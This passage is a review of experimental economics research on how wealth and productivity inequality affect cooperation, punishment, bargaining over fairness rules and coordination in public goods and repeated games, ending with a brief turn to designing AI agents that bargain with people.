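In the experiment by Hauser and colleagues, the pairs with unequal wealth and equal productivity also had a Gini coefficient of 0.25. The poorer player contributed 54.4% and the richer one 47.2%, a smaller gap in the same direction.

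This pattern is difficult to explain by a dislike of unequal payoffs. Because everyone gets an equal part of the pot, rich players who wanted to reduce inequality would give a larger share than the poor. Suchon and Théroude suggest instead that people care about money and about doing their part compared with others. If a player expects the others to give an average share ŝ, and each unit contributed returns α to every member, the player's best share is

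s = ŝ − (1 − α)e/(2γ),

where γ measures how much the player dislikes departing from what others do. Giving the same share costs a rich player more money, so the rich give less. If ŝ is 60%, α is 0.4 and γ is 150, a player with 75 units gives 45% and one with 25 gives 55%.

But the formula implies that the poor will give a larger share as they become poorer, unless they expect less of others. With endowments of 90 and 10 and the same expectations, the poor player would give 58%. The poor did not give more in the pooled data, so Suchon and Théroude assume that inequality lowers people's expectations of others. Earlier experiments make this plausible, but the pooled data include no measure of these expectations. The formula also cannot easily explain why greater inequality did not widen the gap in giving between rich and poor in the first round, when the cost of giving was already higher for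 the rich. The gap seems to develop as group members respond to one another, perhaps because they discover that they were following different rules.

### Why the findings conflict

Suchon and Théroude list three experiments in which inequality either had no effect on contributions or increased them. Two took place in South Africa, and Suchon and Théroude suggest that living in one of the world's most unequal countries may have affected the participants. Studies have also reached opposite conclusions about whether rich people are less generous than poor people. Some rely on surveys of household income and charitable giving, so the rich and poor may differ in many other ways. Assigning wealth at random in an experiment avoids this problem, but having extra tokens for a few rounds may not make someone think like a rich person.

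Part of the disagreement is only about what to measure. At a Gini coefficient of 0.25, a rich member with 75 tokens would give about 31 (41%), while a poor member with 25 would give about 13. The rich thus contribute a smaller share of their wealth than the poor, but more than twice as many tokens. Researchers could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same behaviour, depending on whether they report shares or amounts. Choosing a measure also means choosing between the two fairness rules that the players themselves may disagree about.

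Whether people can see one another's wealth may also matter. In a 2015 experiment by Nishi and others, participants played a public goods game with their neighbours in a network. According to Suchon and Théroude's summary, inequality alone lowered the group's welfare only slightly, but it lowered it more when wealth was visible, because the rich then cooperated less. In the pooled data, however, unequal groups contributed about 12 percentage points more in experiments where members could observe each other's endowments. This is weaker evidence than a direct test, because the experiments compared may differ in other respects. The games also differ, since Nishi's participants interacted with neighbours instead of in fixed groups.

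Visible wealth can also attract cooperation. Melamed, Simpson and colleagues (2022), in *Inequality and cooperation in social networks*, placed 1,080 people in 40 networks whose connections could change. When a wealthy partner's cooperation was worth more than a poor partner's, participants cooperated more with wealthy partners and tried to connect with them. As in the aligned pairs, wealth made a person's contributions more valuable to others, but here the benefits were not shared equally among everyone, and inequality in the network grew.

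People who lost a quiz largely accepted that the winner deserved more, so the origin of wealth may also matter in public goods games. In Suchon and Théroude's data, the gap in giving between rich and poor widened with inequality whether endowments were earned or assigned by the experimenter. When endowments were assigned, a rise of 0.1 in the Gini coefficient lowered the share given by the rich by 2.3 percentage points, and the poor gave slightly more. When endowments were earned, the same rise lowered the share given by the rich by 6.3 points and the share given by the poor by 4.4.

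Perhaps people who have earned their money feel entitled to keep it, though this doesn't explain why the poor gave less. The comparison includes only six experiments with earned endowments, and "earned" covers any endowment that depended on what players did earlier. Some players may have become rich by winning a contest and others by contributing little in previous rounds. In the second case, the rich would contribute less because they were uncooperative to begin with, and the poor would have good reason to stop contributing to a group that had taken advantage of them.

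Finally, inequality can help when the game makes it clear who should contribute. In a best-shot game, where only the largest contribution counts, equal players may all wait for someone else to contribute. Suchon and Théroude note that when endowments differ, most rich players accept that they should be the ones to contribute, so wealth serves as a focal point. Groups that must reach a fixed target often settle on contributions proportional to wealth. The linear public goods game has no target and no obvious contributor, so unequal members have less to guide them towards a common rule.

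## Punishment when group members disagree about fair shares

Unequal groups may still be able to enforce a common rule if their members can punish each other. Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter studied peer punishment in 2000 and 2002 by adding a second stage to the public goods game. After seeing what everyone had contributed, each player could spend money to reduce another player's earnings. In the 2002 experiment nobody met the same person twice, so a punisher could not profit from the target's better behaviour later. Players punished low contributors anyway, and contributions rose instead of declining.

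Reuben and Riedl (2013), in *Enforcement of Contribution Norms in Public Good Games with Heterogeneous Populations*, tested the same kind of punishment in equal and unequal groups. Groups of three stayed together for ten rounds. In the equal groups, each player had 20 points a round, and every point contributed returned half a point to each member. A player could spend 1 point to take 3 points from another member. Players contributed 4.2 points on average without punishment and 16.2 with it. In 5 of the 11 equal groups with punishment, everyone contributed everything in at least half of the rounds. A player in those groups who kept back a point gained half a point and lost 1.74 to punishment.

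But the cost of punishment offset roughly two-thirds of the earnings gain from higher contributions. If everyone contributes c points, each player earns 20 + c/2 before punishment, so the higher contributions alone would have raised average earnings from 22.1 to 28.1 points. Each player also gave and received about one punishment point a round, at a combined cost of about 4 points. Reuben and Riedl found no significant increase in earnings over the ten rounds, although earnings were rising in groups with punishment and falling in groups without it.

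Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran a public goods game with punishment in 16 cities and found that players in some cities often punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had. They called this antisocial punishment, and where it was common, the chance to punish increased cooperation much less. Such punishment is hard to explain as anything but spite or revenge when group members are equals, but when they are unequal it may be an attempt to enforce a fairness norm.

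### Three rules for the same total

Suppose three people have 20, 20 and 40 points, and together they contribute 40 to the pot. As before, each member gets back half of that total, which is 20 points.

| Rule | Contributions | Money kept | Final earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal contributions | 13.3, 13.3, 13.3 | 6.7, 6.7, 26.7 | 26.7, 26.7, 46.7 |
| Proportional to endowment | 10, 10, 20 | 10, 10, 20 | 30, 30, 40 |
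| Equal remaining money | 6.7, 6.7, 26.7 | 13.3, 13.3, 13.3 | 33.3, 33.3, 33.3 |

If the three contribute 10, 10 and 20, each has given a fair share under the proportional rule. The two poorer members have each given 3.3 too little under the equal-contributions rule, and the richer member has given 6.7 too little under the rule that everyone should keep the same amount. A poorer member who believes in this last rule may therefore punish the richer one, who gave twice as much. This is antisocial punishment as Herrmann and his colleagues defined it, though the punisher would call it fair.

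Unequal returns create a similar conflict. Suppose everyone has 20 points, but each point in the pot returns 0.75 to one member and 0.5 to each of the other two. If all three contribute equally, the favoured member earns more. To equalise earnings, that member has to contribute twice as much as each of the others. Under a third rule, members contribute in proportion to their benefits, so the favoured member contributes one and a half times as much as each of the others.

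### Which rule groups enforce

Reuben and Riedl compared their equal groups with three kinds of unequal groups. In the first two, one member had 40 points and the others had 20 each. The richer member could contribute all 40 points in one of these, but at most 20 in the other. In the third, one member had the higher return of 0.75.

In a survey, 225 students who did not play the game first said what they thought a neutral arbitrator would consider fair. The most common answer for every kind of group was that everyone should contribute the maximum, but 59% gave this answer for equal groups and only 31% for groups with unequal returns. The students then said what two members should contribute if the third gave less than the maximum.

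| Group | Equal contributions | Proportional to endowment or return | Equal earnings | The maximum anyway | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 74% | same rule | same rule | 13% | 13% |
| Unequal wealth, limit of 20 | 32% | 24% | 14% | 3% | 27% |
| Unequal wealth, no limit | 12% | 36% | 26% | 2% | 24% |
| Unequal returns | 16% | 24% | 29% | 0% | 31% |

No rule had majority support in any of the unequal groups, even among people with nothing to gain, but the players mostly settled on one. The next table gives average contributions, with the favoured member's listed second. The last two columns show the contribution each side seemed to expect from the favoured member, as a multiple of the others' contribution.

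| Group | Without punishment | With punishment | Expected by the others | Expected by the favoured member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal wealth, limit of 20 | 6.8, 9.4 | 15.7, 15.3 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Unequal wealth, no limit | 7.5, 9.1 | 15.4, 28.3 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Unequal returns | 8.6, 9.9 | 12.2, 14.6 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Reuben and Riedl inferred these expectations from the punishment, using only groups that did not regularly contribute in full. For each possible ratio between two players' contributions, they calculated how well departures from it predicted who got punished, and kept the ratio that predicted best.

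When wealth was unequal, richer and poorer members enforced much the same rule. Without the limit on contributions, the rule was to contribute roughly in proportion to wealth, and with the limit it was to contribute equally. The richer member had 40 points in both versions and earned almost twice as much as the others under the limit. Contributions under the limit averaged well below the maximum, so the richer member could usually have given more. Players who mainly disliked unequal earnings should therefore have asked the richer member to contribute more than the others in both versions. The limit apparently changed what people thought a full share was, much as a label changes which option stands out.

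Contributions followed the proportional rule only approximately. Richer members who could contribute their whole endowment gave 71% of it, and poorer ones gave 77%. Suchon and Théroude found the same kind of gap in their pooled data, whether or not players could punish.

Without punishment, contributions fell towards zero in all four kinds of group, and differences between the roles disappeared. Having a view about fairness was evidently not enough to make people act on it.

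When returns were unequal, members seemed to enforce the rule that suited them. Those with the lower return punished as if the favoured member should contribute twice as much as they did, while the favoured member punished as if everyone should contribute the same. This result is fragile because it comes from only six groups. When Reuben and Riedl added the groups that had reached full contributions, the lower-return members also appeared to enforce a rule closer to equal contributions.

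### Feuds

Players in that experiment never learned who had punished them, so they could not take revenge on a particular person. Nikiforakis, Noussair and Wilkening (2012), in *Normative conflict and feuds*, let players punish those who had punished them. They compared groups whose members all got the same return from the public good with groups in which some members had earned a higher return in an earlier task. Punishment was much more likely to provoke counter-punishment when returns differed. The possibility of a feud helped sustain cooperation, but feuds reduced earnings by as much as the extra cooperation raised them. According to Gangadharan, Nikiforakis and Villeval (2017), in *Normative conflict and the limits of self-governance in heterogeneous populations*, members with high returns had tried to enforce the largest total earnings, and those with low returns had tried to enforce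 equality.

A short feud can use up most of what a group gains by cooperating. Suppose three players each contribute 10 points to a pot, and each point in the pot returns 0.75 to one player and 0.5 to each of the others. The 30 points pay out 52.5, a gain of 22.5. A lower-return player thinks the favoured player should have given 20, and assigns two punishment points. The favoured player, who gave as much as anyone, assigns two in return. At the rates Reuben and Riedl used, each punishment point costs the punisher 1 point and the target 3. Each of the two players therefore spends 2 points and loses another 6, and together they destroy 16 of the 22.5 points gained.

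A free rider who gets punished can usually guess why, but someone who has followed a reasonable rule is more likely to suspect the punisher of greed or malice. *Experimental Evidence Shows That Negative Motive Attribution Drives Counter-Punishment* (Muñoz-Herrera and Nikiforakis, 2020) traces the desire to retaliate to such suspicions, which would help explain why rival rules lead to feuds.

Some kinds of inequality make enforcement easier. When one punisher is enough, each group member may wait for someone else to punish. Przepiorka and Diekmann (2018), in *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement*, found that members of equal groups became less willing to punish as the group grew. When one member could punish at lower cost than the rest, groups left punishment to that member without discussing it. The cost difference acted as a focal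 point for who should punish, but it could not settle what deserved punishment.

### Disagreement without conflict

Unequal groups differ from equal ones in both their payoffs and how much their members disagree about fairness. Otten, Buskens and colleagues (2020), in *Heterogeneous groups cooperate in public good problems despite normative disagreements*, varied only the disagreement. They asked 192 participants in Utrecht what members with high and low returns ought to contribute, before anyone knew their own return. They then formed 64 groups of three, some with similar views and some with conflicting ones, without telling participants how. Every group had returns of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.5 and played ten rounds with anonymous punishment, as in Reuben and Riedl's groups with unequal returns.

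About a fifth of participants wanted everyone to contribute all 20 points, another fifth wanted 20 from the high-return member and 10 from the others, and another fifth wanted 15 from the high-return member and 10 from the others. Sorting participants into divided and like-minded groups worked well. The extra amount that participants thought the high-return member should give varied by 7.7 points within the divided groups and by only 1.2 within the like-minded ones.

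Yet the divided groups contributed 14.2 points on average and the like-minded ones 13.6, a difference that was not statistically significant. The two kinds of group punished about equally often. With 32 groups of each kind, the experiment could have missed a small harmful effect, but the margin of error makes a loss of more than about 1.4 points unlikely. Contributions depended strongly on the group members' average view of what was fair, with a correlation above 0.8 in the early rounds.

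The pattern of punishment may explain why disagreement did so little damage. Low-return members who contributed at least 10 points were rarely punished, although many participants thought they should give more. High-return members who gave only 10 were punished, since hardly anyone's fairness rule allowed it. Participants seem to have tolerated any contribution that a reasonable person could defend. This conflicts with Reuben and Riedl's estimate that high-return members enforced equal contributions, which came from very few groups.

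Otten and colleagues conclude that groups with unequal returns contribute less than they could because many members want equal earnings, or accept that others want them. But equality was an odd goal in this game. If everyone contributes 20, the low-return members earn 30 each and the high-return member earns 45. If the low-return members contribute only 10 each, all three earn 30. Equalizing earnings therefore takes 15 points from one member and gives the others nothing. People bargaining over contracts almost never chose such an outcome, but stating a view here did not reduce participants' earnings.

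The payoffs may also help explain why these groups did not fight. Low-return members earned the same under both rules, as long as they both followed the same one, so they had little reason to insist on either. The design removed other causes of conflict too. Participants did not know that their partners disagreed with them, and nobody could take revenge on an identified punisher. Participants also received their returns at random, whereas the high-return players in the feud experiment had earned theirs and may have felt entitled to the benefit. Disagreement is probably much more likely to cause conflict when people can see it, have money at stake and know whom to blame. No experiment has yet changed these conditions one at a time while sorting people by their views.

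In the second part of the same experiment, participants played another ten rounds in new groups that mixed old and new members. *Cooperation between newcomers and incumbents* (Otten, Buskens and colleagues, 2021) reports that differing standards between newcomers and existing members weakened members' identification with the group and made a shared norm less likely to emerge, but did not reduce contributions. Members punished newcomers who contributed little, and the newcomers adjusted to the higher standard.

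### Talking and voting

If groups do badly because nobody knows which fairness rule applies, they should do better when they can discuss it. Gangadharan and colleagues tested this with 246 students in Lyon. Groups of six played 20 rounds, and each player had 20 tokens a round. In equal groups, each token put in the pot returned 0.3 to every member. In unequal groups, it returned 0.4 to the three members who had done better in an encryption task and 0.2 to the other three. Some groups could chat for a few minutes before rounds 1, 6, 11 and 16. Players could reward each other but not punish, and each reward cost the giver 0.5 tokens and gave the receiver 1.5.

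| | Contributions, equal groups | Contributions, unequal groups | Earnings, equal groups | Earnings, unequal groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chat | 5.4 | 7.0 | 25.6 | 27.0 |
| Chat | 19.6 | 14.0 | 46.4 | 39.5 |

Chat raised contributions in both kinds of group, but by only about half as many tokens in the unequal groups. Of the 17 unequal groups that could talk, 16 settled on a stable rule, but most of them chose one that did not produce the largest total. The table shows the three most common rules, with the high-return members' figures first and earnings calculated before rewards.

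| Contributions | Earnings | Group total | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 20 | 48, 24 | 216 | 4 |
| 20, 10 | 36, 28 | 192 | 3 |
| 20, 5 | 30, 30 | 180 | 6 |

Two other groups ended with contributions of 20 and 15. In another group, the low-return members gave nothing. Gangadharan and colleagues also count this as a compromise, although those members then earned more than the others. Cooperation collapsed in the last group.

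All three rules in the table are efficient, because any change that helps one side hurts the other. Unlike in the Utrecht game, the low-return members gain from equality, earning 30 tokens instead of 24, so the choice is another asymmetric bargaining problem. If the disagreement outcome is that nobody contributes, the utilitarian function selects contributions of 20 and 20, and the egalitarian function selects 20 and 5. The Nash product requires about 13 tokens from the low-return members and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule about 11, so the groups that chose 20 and 10 were close to both.

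Groups could have used rewards to avoid the conflict. If all six members had contributed everything and the high-return members had then sent most of the rewards to the others, everyone would have ended up with about 43 tokens. Groups hardly ever discussed this, and high-return members received slightly more reward points than low-return ones (11.6 against 10.9). Players seem to have treated rewarding as a separate task because any exchange of rewards made money for the group. One group arranged for each player to reward the next one on the list. High-return members may also have seen no need to compensate anyone for an advantage they had earned.

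Communication enabled groups to agree on a rule, but most still did not put the total first. It is less clear whether talking would prevent feuds, because participants in this experiment could not punish each other.

A vote could also decide which rule applies, and it would bind people who disagreed. The evidence for this is thin and not very encouraging. Noussair and Tan (2011) let groups vote on a system of punishment when some members' contributions were worth more than others'. Gangadharan and colleagues report that the groups failed to establish a system that worked well, though the experiment had no groups whose members' contributions were worth the same for comparison. In *The Hard Problem of Cooperation*, Eriksson and Strimling (2012) divided people into cooperative and uncooperative groups according to their earlier choices. When the experimenters imposed rules demanding high contributions,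 with monitoring, rewards and heavy punishments, even the uncooperative groups mostly complied. When the uncooperative groups could vote on the rules themselves, they did not achieve high cooperation. These groups differed from the others in their willingness to contribute, not their means, so their failure doesn't show how a vote between rival fairness rules would turn out. But voters who can choose the rule can usually also choose how strictly to enforce it, and people who expect to lose from strict enforcement have a reason to vote against it.

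## Repeated games with several ways to cooperate

Unlike group members who can talk or vote to choose a rule, partners who cannot talk have to find one through their choices over repeated rounds. Repetition makes many patterns of cooperation stable, so two people who both want to cooperate can still fail if each follows a different pattern.

### Taking turns

Suppose two players can reach payoffs of either (10, 4) or (4, 10). In a single round, one of them has to accept 4, even if they toss a coin to decide which. If they play repeatedly, they can alternate, and each averages 7 a round. Like a coin toss, taking turns treats both players equally without lowering the total. It is also easier to enforce, because a player who refuses to accept 4 when it is their turn can expect the other to stop accepting it in later rounds.

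The players still have to decide who goes first, but much less depends on it. If there is always a probability δ of another round, the player who starts with 10 averages

(10 + 4δ)/(1 + δ)

a round, and the other averages (4 + 10δ)/(1 + δ). With δ at 0.9, these come to 7.16 and 6.84.

Cason, Lau and Mui (2012), in *Learning, Teaching, and Turn Taking in the Repeated Assignment Game*, studied how pairs find this solution. In their game, two people fishing the same waters each choose a good spot or a bad one. Someone alone at a spot keeps the whole catch, and two people at the same spot share it.

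| | Low conflict | High conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Both at the good spot | 49 each | 60 each |
| One at each spot | 98 and 42 | 120 and 20 |
| Both at the bad spot | 21 each | 10 each |
| Average from taking turns | 70 each | 70 each |

The good spot always pays more in a single round, whatever the other player does, so two selfish players would both go there. In a repeated game, the threat of going there for good can sustain turn-taking. Let h and l be the values of the good and bad spots. A player whose turn it is to take the bad spot averages (l + δh)/(1 + δ) by complying and h/2 by refusing, so complying pays if

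δ ≥ 1 − 2l/h.

Selfish players can sustain turn-taking only if δ is at least 1/7 in the low-conflict game and 2/3 in the high-conflict game. Cason and colleagues set δ at 0.9, so selfish players could have sustained turn-taking in both.

In the experiment, 192 students in Hong Kong each played seven matches, always with a new partner and without communication. Among matches that lasted more than four rounds, pairs took turns in 40% of low-conflict matches but only 19% of high-conflict ones. When pairs took turns, one player typically took the bad spot in the first round and the other took it in the second, and they hardly ever stopped once they had started. The remaining pairs mostly failed to cooperate at all, with both players going to the good spot, rather than settling into a pattern that favoured one of them.

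To start taking turns, one player has to give way first. A player who goes to the bad spot while the other stays at the good one loses 7 points in the low-conflict game and 40 in the high-conflict game. Once the players are taking turns, each round brings in 21 more points than not cooperating in the low-conflict game, but only 10 more in the high-conflict game. Players who tried to start taking turns succeeded in 48% of low-conflict matches and needed only 4% to break even. In the high-conflict game, they succeeded in 32% of matches and would have needed 51%.

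Players who had taken turns with one partner tended to start the pattern with the next. In both games, every pair in which both players had taken turns before did so in matches of more than four rounds. Players who succeeded early may have been more cooperative to begin with, which weakens this as evidence of learning. But the share of pairs taking turns also rose from 18% in the first match to 52% in the last two in the low-conflict game, and from 4% to 24% in the other game, so at least some players must have learned.

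### When cooperation pays one player more

Simple alternation is fair in the fishing game because the game is symmetric. Beckenkamp, Hennig-Schmidt and Maier-Rigaud (2007), in *Cooperation in Symmetric and Asymmetric Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, compared two symmetric dilemmas, one high-paying and one low-paying, with an asymmetric one. In the asymmetric game, player 1 had the payoffs of the high-paying game and player 2 had those of the low-paying game. Any difference in behaviour from the symmetric games must therefore come from what the other player could earn or was likely to do. Nine pairs played each game, each for 40 rounds. The table gives player 1's payoff first.

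| | Symmetric, high | Symmetric, low | Asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 12, 12 | 8, 8 | 12, 8 |
| Only player 1 defects | 18, 0 | 12, 0 | 18, 0 |
| Only player 2 defects | 0, 18 | 0, 12 | 0, 12 |
| Both defect | 6, 6 | 4, 4 | 6, 4 |
| Cooperative choices | 59% | 70% | 39% |
| Rounds in which both cooperated | 48% | 65% | 22% |
| Pairs with more than 20 rounds of joint cooperation in a row | 4 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 1 of 9 |

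Asymmetry lowered cooperation considerably, though with so few pairs the difference in cooperative choices was only just significant in a one-sided test. Players knew which round was the last, so purely selfish players who expected each other to be selfish too would have defected in every round of all three games.

Partners in the asymmetric game could have equalised their earnings. If player 1 always cooperates and player 2 defects in every fourth round, player 1 earns 12 + 12 + 12 + 0 and player 2 earns 8 + 8 + 8 + 12, so both average 9. No pair did this. One pair took turns defecting for the last 20 rounds, which paid player 1 an average of only 9 and player 2 only 6. Their earnings were still unequal, and both would have earned more by always cooperating.

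Some of the choices suggest that the disadvantaged players (player 2) were trying to equalise earnings. After a round in which both had cooperated, player 2 broke off cooperation nine times and player 1 only twice. After a round in which both had defected, player 1 offered to cooperate 28 times and player 2 only 11 times. But these counts come from a few pairs, and Beckenkamp and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in who tried to restore cooperation. Overall, player 2 cooperated almost as often as player 1 (37% against 41%). If player 2's defections were meant to equalise earnings, they mostly failed. Disadvantaged players earned €9.28 on average and advantaged ones €12.85, while constant cooperation would have paid them €12.80 and €19.20.

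The advantaged player, player 1, also had good reason to resist the equalising pattern, because player 1 loses three points a round under it and player 2 gains only one. In the experiments with contracts and public goods, people were similarly reluctant to give up a lot for a small gain to someone else. A disadvantaged player may see an occasional defection as fair compensation, while the other player sees it as a broken agreement and defects in return.

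Older experiments that Beckenkamp and colleagues review give mixed support to this explanation. Sheposh and Gallo (1973) tripled one player's payoffs. The disadvantaged players then cooperated in 25% of rounds and the advantaged players in 37%, close to the 39% in the symmetric game. Talley (1974) found that letting players see each other's payoffs increased cooperation in symmetric games but reduced it in asymmetric ones, mainly because disadvantaged players cooperated less. Players who divided lottery tickets likewise moved away from equal chances only when the player with the smaller prize knew about the other's larger prize.

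In a 1999 experiment, Croson added 10 points to all of one player's payoffs and subtracted 10 from all of the other's, which left each player's gain from defecting unchanged. Cooperation still fell from 78% to 63%, with no significant difference between the two roles. Players changed partners, so evening out earnings over several rounds cannot explain this drop. Perhaps both players expected less cooperation from someone in a different position.

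Pairs can find more complicated patterns, especially if they can talk. In a 1965 experiment by Lave, joint cooperation paid 2 to one player and 5 to the other. Several pairs took turns defecting, which gave each player an average of 2.5. One pair found they could cooperate for five rounds and let the disadvantaged player defect in the sixth, which raised the average to 3.33 each. Most pairs failed to understand each other's signals. Murnighan and King (1992) found that cooperation in asymmetric dilemmas was rare when players could not communicate.

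### Two rules for reaching a target

Players in these dilemmas had to invent a fair pattern. Wang, Couto and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperation and coordination in heterogeneous populations*, instead gave pairs a target that they could reach by following either of two very simple rules. In their threshold public goods game, player i has eᵢ tokens each round, contributes cᵢ of them and has a productivity of pᵢ. If p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ reaches a target, each player earns

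eᵢ − cᵢ + 20.

If total contributions fall short of the target, each player loses their contribution, cᵢ, and keeps only the rest of their endowment, eᵢ − cᵢ. Contributions beyond the target earn no extra reward.

The 558 participants each played 20 rounds with one partner, then switched roles and played 20 more with another. Partners saw each other's contributions after every round. The next table gives the contributions required under equal amounts and equal shares, the two rules from the linear public goods game.

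| Treatment | Endowments | Productivities | Target | Equal amounts | Equal shares | Target reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full equality | 24, 24 | 1, 1 | 24 | 12, 12 | 12, 12 | 94.9% |
| Moderately unequal wealth | 32, 16 | 1, 1 | 24 | 12, 12 | 16, 8 | 76.5% |
| Very unequal wealth | 36, 12 | 1, 1 | 24 | 12, 12 | 18, 6 | 77.3% |
| Moderately unequal productivity | 24, 24 | 2, 1 | 36 | 12, 12 | 12, 12 | 88.6% |
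| Very unequal productivity | 24, 24 | 3, 1 | 48 | 12, 12 | 12, 12 | 94.2% |

When the two rules required the same contributions, most pairs quickly settled on 12 tokens each. When wealth was unequal, the rules conflicted, and pairs missed the target in almost a quarter of rounds. Tripling one player's wealth relative to the other's harmed coordination no more than doubling it. Pairs in every treatment improved over time, but those with unequal wealth often needed many rounds to coordinate.

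Wang and colleagues attribute the delay to mismatched expectations. Suppose the richer player has 32 tokens and contributes 12, expecting both to give equal amounts, while the poorer one contributes 8, expecting both to give equal shares of their endowments. Their total of 20 is 4 short of the target. Each has followed a defensible rule, but also the one that requires less from them. If each follows the other rule, they contribute 28 and waste 4 tokens.

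In about a quarter of the pairs with unequal wealth, both players kept giving half of what they had. Others gave equal amounts, gave nothing, or settled somewhere in between. In the moderately unequal treatment, richer players gave 13.9 tokens on average and poorer players gave 8.1. In the very unequal treatment, the averages were 14.0 and 7.3. Equal shares was still the most common outcome by the last round. It was also clearly the most common answer when participants said afterwards what they considered fair, though many had not followed it.

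Part of the reason may be what the rules paid.

| | Earnings with 32 and 16 tokens | Earnings with 36 and 12 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody contributes | 32, 16 | 36, 12 |
| Equal amounts | 40, 24 | 44, 20 |
| Equal shares | 36, 28 | 38, 26 |
| Equal earnings | 32, 32 | 32, 32 |

Under equal amounts, both players gain 8 tokens over not contributing, so the egalitarian function and the Nash product select this rule. Under equal shares, the richer player gains only 4 tokens in the first case and 2 in the second. Equal shares is also riskier for that player, because someone who contributes 18 tokens to win 20 gains on average only if the chance of reaching the target exceeds 90%, compared with 60% for someone who contributes 12.

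Richer players could therefore have held back out of caution or self-interest without expecting a different rule. The pattern of failures doesn't rule this out. When pairs missed the target, usually either the richer player alone or both players had given less than half of their tokens. It was seldom the poorer player alone. But this count assumes that both players should give the same share of their tokens. By that standard, the richer player in the example above is responsible for the failure, despite giving more tokens than the poorer one.

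The stronger evidence for mismatched expectations is that unequal productivity caused so little trouble. Players who differ in productivity are just as unequal, but both rules still require 12 tokens from each. The comparison isn't perfect, because the more productive player can profitably reach the target alone, so a pair cannot get stuck at contributing nothing. However, equal players can get stuck there, and they reached the target most often.

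Computer simulations also suggest that first expectations matter. Wang and colleagues used a model called replicator dynamics, in which strategies that earn more than average become more common. When every possible contribution was equally common at the start, the model predicted that nobody would contribute in the first three treatments, and that the more productive player would contribute everything in the other two. When the simulation started from participants' actual first-round choices, it predicted the most common final outcome in all five treatments. This second prediction was easier to get right, since players' first choices already leaned towards a fair division. It shows that learning can preserve an existing focal point, but does not explain how that focal point arose.

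Fairness also kept players from earning the largest total. With productivities of 3 and 1, the more productive player can reach the target alone by contributing 16 tokens, which leaves that player with 28 and the other with 44. Contributing 12 each leaves both with 32, so the pair earns 8 tokens less a round. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *How does inequality affect cooperation and coordination?* (2023) reports that even the players who would have gained from the total-maximising outcome quickly accepted equal contributions, although they would have gained three times what their partners lost. Most pairs in the contract experiment also chose equality at that ratio, so a strong preference for it here is not surprising, especially as these players could not talk. Every participant also took both roles, and the total-maximising outcome would have paid an average of 36 over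 the two. But someone who accepted the lower payoff in the first half could not be sure that a new partner would do the same in the second.

### Groups that risk losing everything

In larger groups, people can lose more than their contributions if the group misses a target. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) studied groups whose members all suffer if their combined contributions are too small. In *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011) added inequality and communication.

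Their 240 students in Magdeburg played in groups of six. Each started with €40 and could contribute €0, €2 or €4 in each of ten rounds. If the group collected €120, everyone kept the rest of their money. Otherwise, there was a 50% chance that they would all lose it. A computer set the contributions for the first three rounds. In equal groups, it took €2 a round from everyone. In unequal groups, it took €4 a round from three members and nothing from the other three, so when players could first choose, the poor had €28 left and the rich had €40. By then, every group had contributed €36 and needed another €84.

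The table shows what members of unequal groups could expect from different ways of continuing.

| Contributions in the last seven rounds | Rich member's earnings | Poor member's earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from anyone | €20 on average | €14 on average |
| €14 from everyone | €26 | €14 |
| €18 from the rich, €10 from the poor | €22 | €18 |
| €20 from the rich, €8 from the poor | €20 | €20 |

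If the group shares the remaining cost equally, the poor earn no more on average than if the group fails. Equalising earnings leaves the rich no better off on average than failure, although they get a certain €20 instead of a gamble. Both sides can gain only from a split between these two, so they have to bargain over the split as well as reach the threshold.

Half of the groups in each condition could announce how much they planned to contribute, once after the third round and again after the seventh. These pledges were not binding.

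| | Reached €120 without pledges | Reached €120 with pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal groups | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal groups | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

With ten groups in each condition, the difference between five successes and two could easily be chance. The improvement from two to six is somewhat better evidence that pledges help unequal groups, but it was significant only at the 10% level in a one-sided test. Members mostly kept their pledges, and those whose contributions fell further below their pledges were less likely to be in a successful group.

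In the unequal groups that succeeded, rich and poor members each contributed about €20 over the whole game, counting the amounts the computer had taken, so the initial inequality almost disappeared. This happened even in the groups without pledges. Twenty euros is one sixth of the target, so an equal split was both conspicuous and fair. In the groups that failed, the rich contributed €12.83 on average and the poor €18.17.

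In the fourth round, when players made their first choice, rich members of successful groups contributed €3.17 on average, compared with €2.06 for rich members of groups that failed. Over the fourth to sixth rounds, they gave €9.83, compared with €6.67. Tavoni and colleagues conclude that early leadership by the rich was decisive. The fourth-round difference is the best evidence for this, because without pledges players had not yet seen anyone else's choices. But the experimenters did not randomly assign how generous rich members were. A group that happened to have generous rich members needed less from everyone else, so it could have succeeded even if their example had influenced nobody.

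As in other disputes over fairness, opinions depended on people's position. After the game, 90% of poor members agreed that the rich should have contributed more in the later rounds, but only 62% of rich members did. Among the rich, agreement was more common in successful groups (75%) than in failed ones (53%), though some may have adjusted their opinion to what their group had done.

Communication can help even when it doesn't settle the division. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports a later game in which messages about mood and prospects improved results, even in culturally mixed groups. The messages had no effect on committed free riders, but they helped willing contributors keep going when their group had fallen behind.

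## Learning agents trained on different fairness rules

The players in these experiments were people, who can adjust to an unfamiliar partner within a few rounds. Designers of artificial agents have to decide in advance how an agent will treat partners it has never met, and some have looked to experiments on people for guidance. Clifton (2020) argued for this approach in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, an institute that wants to prevent destructive conflict between powerful AI systems.

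Clifton's argument concerns systems that bargain with people or on their behalf. When a person decides whether to accept an offer, the outcome depends on how people actually behave. People reject unfair offers in the ultimatum game, and they often settle on divisions that neither Nash's solution nor the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution predicts. An agent that expected people to be purely selfish would offer its human partner almost nothing, and would usually earn nothing because the partner would reject the offer.

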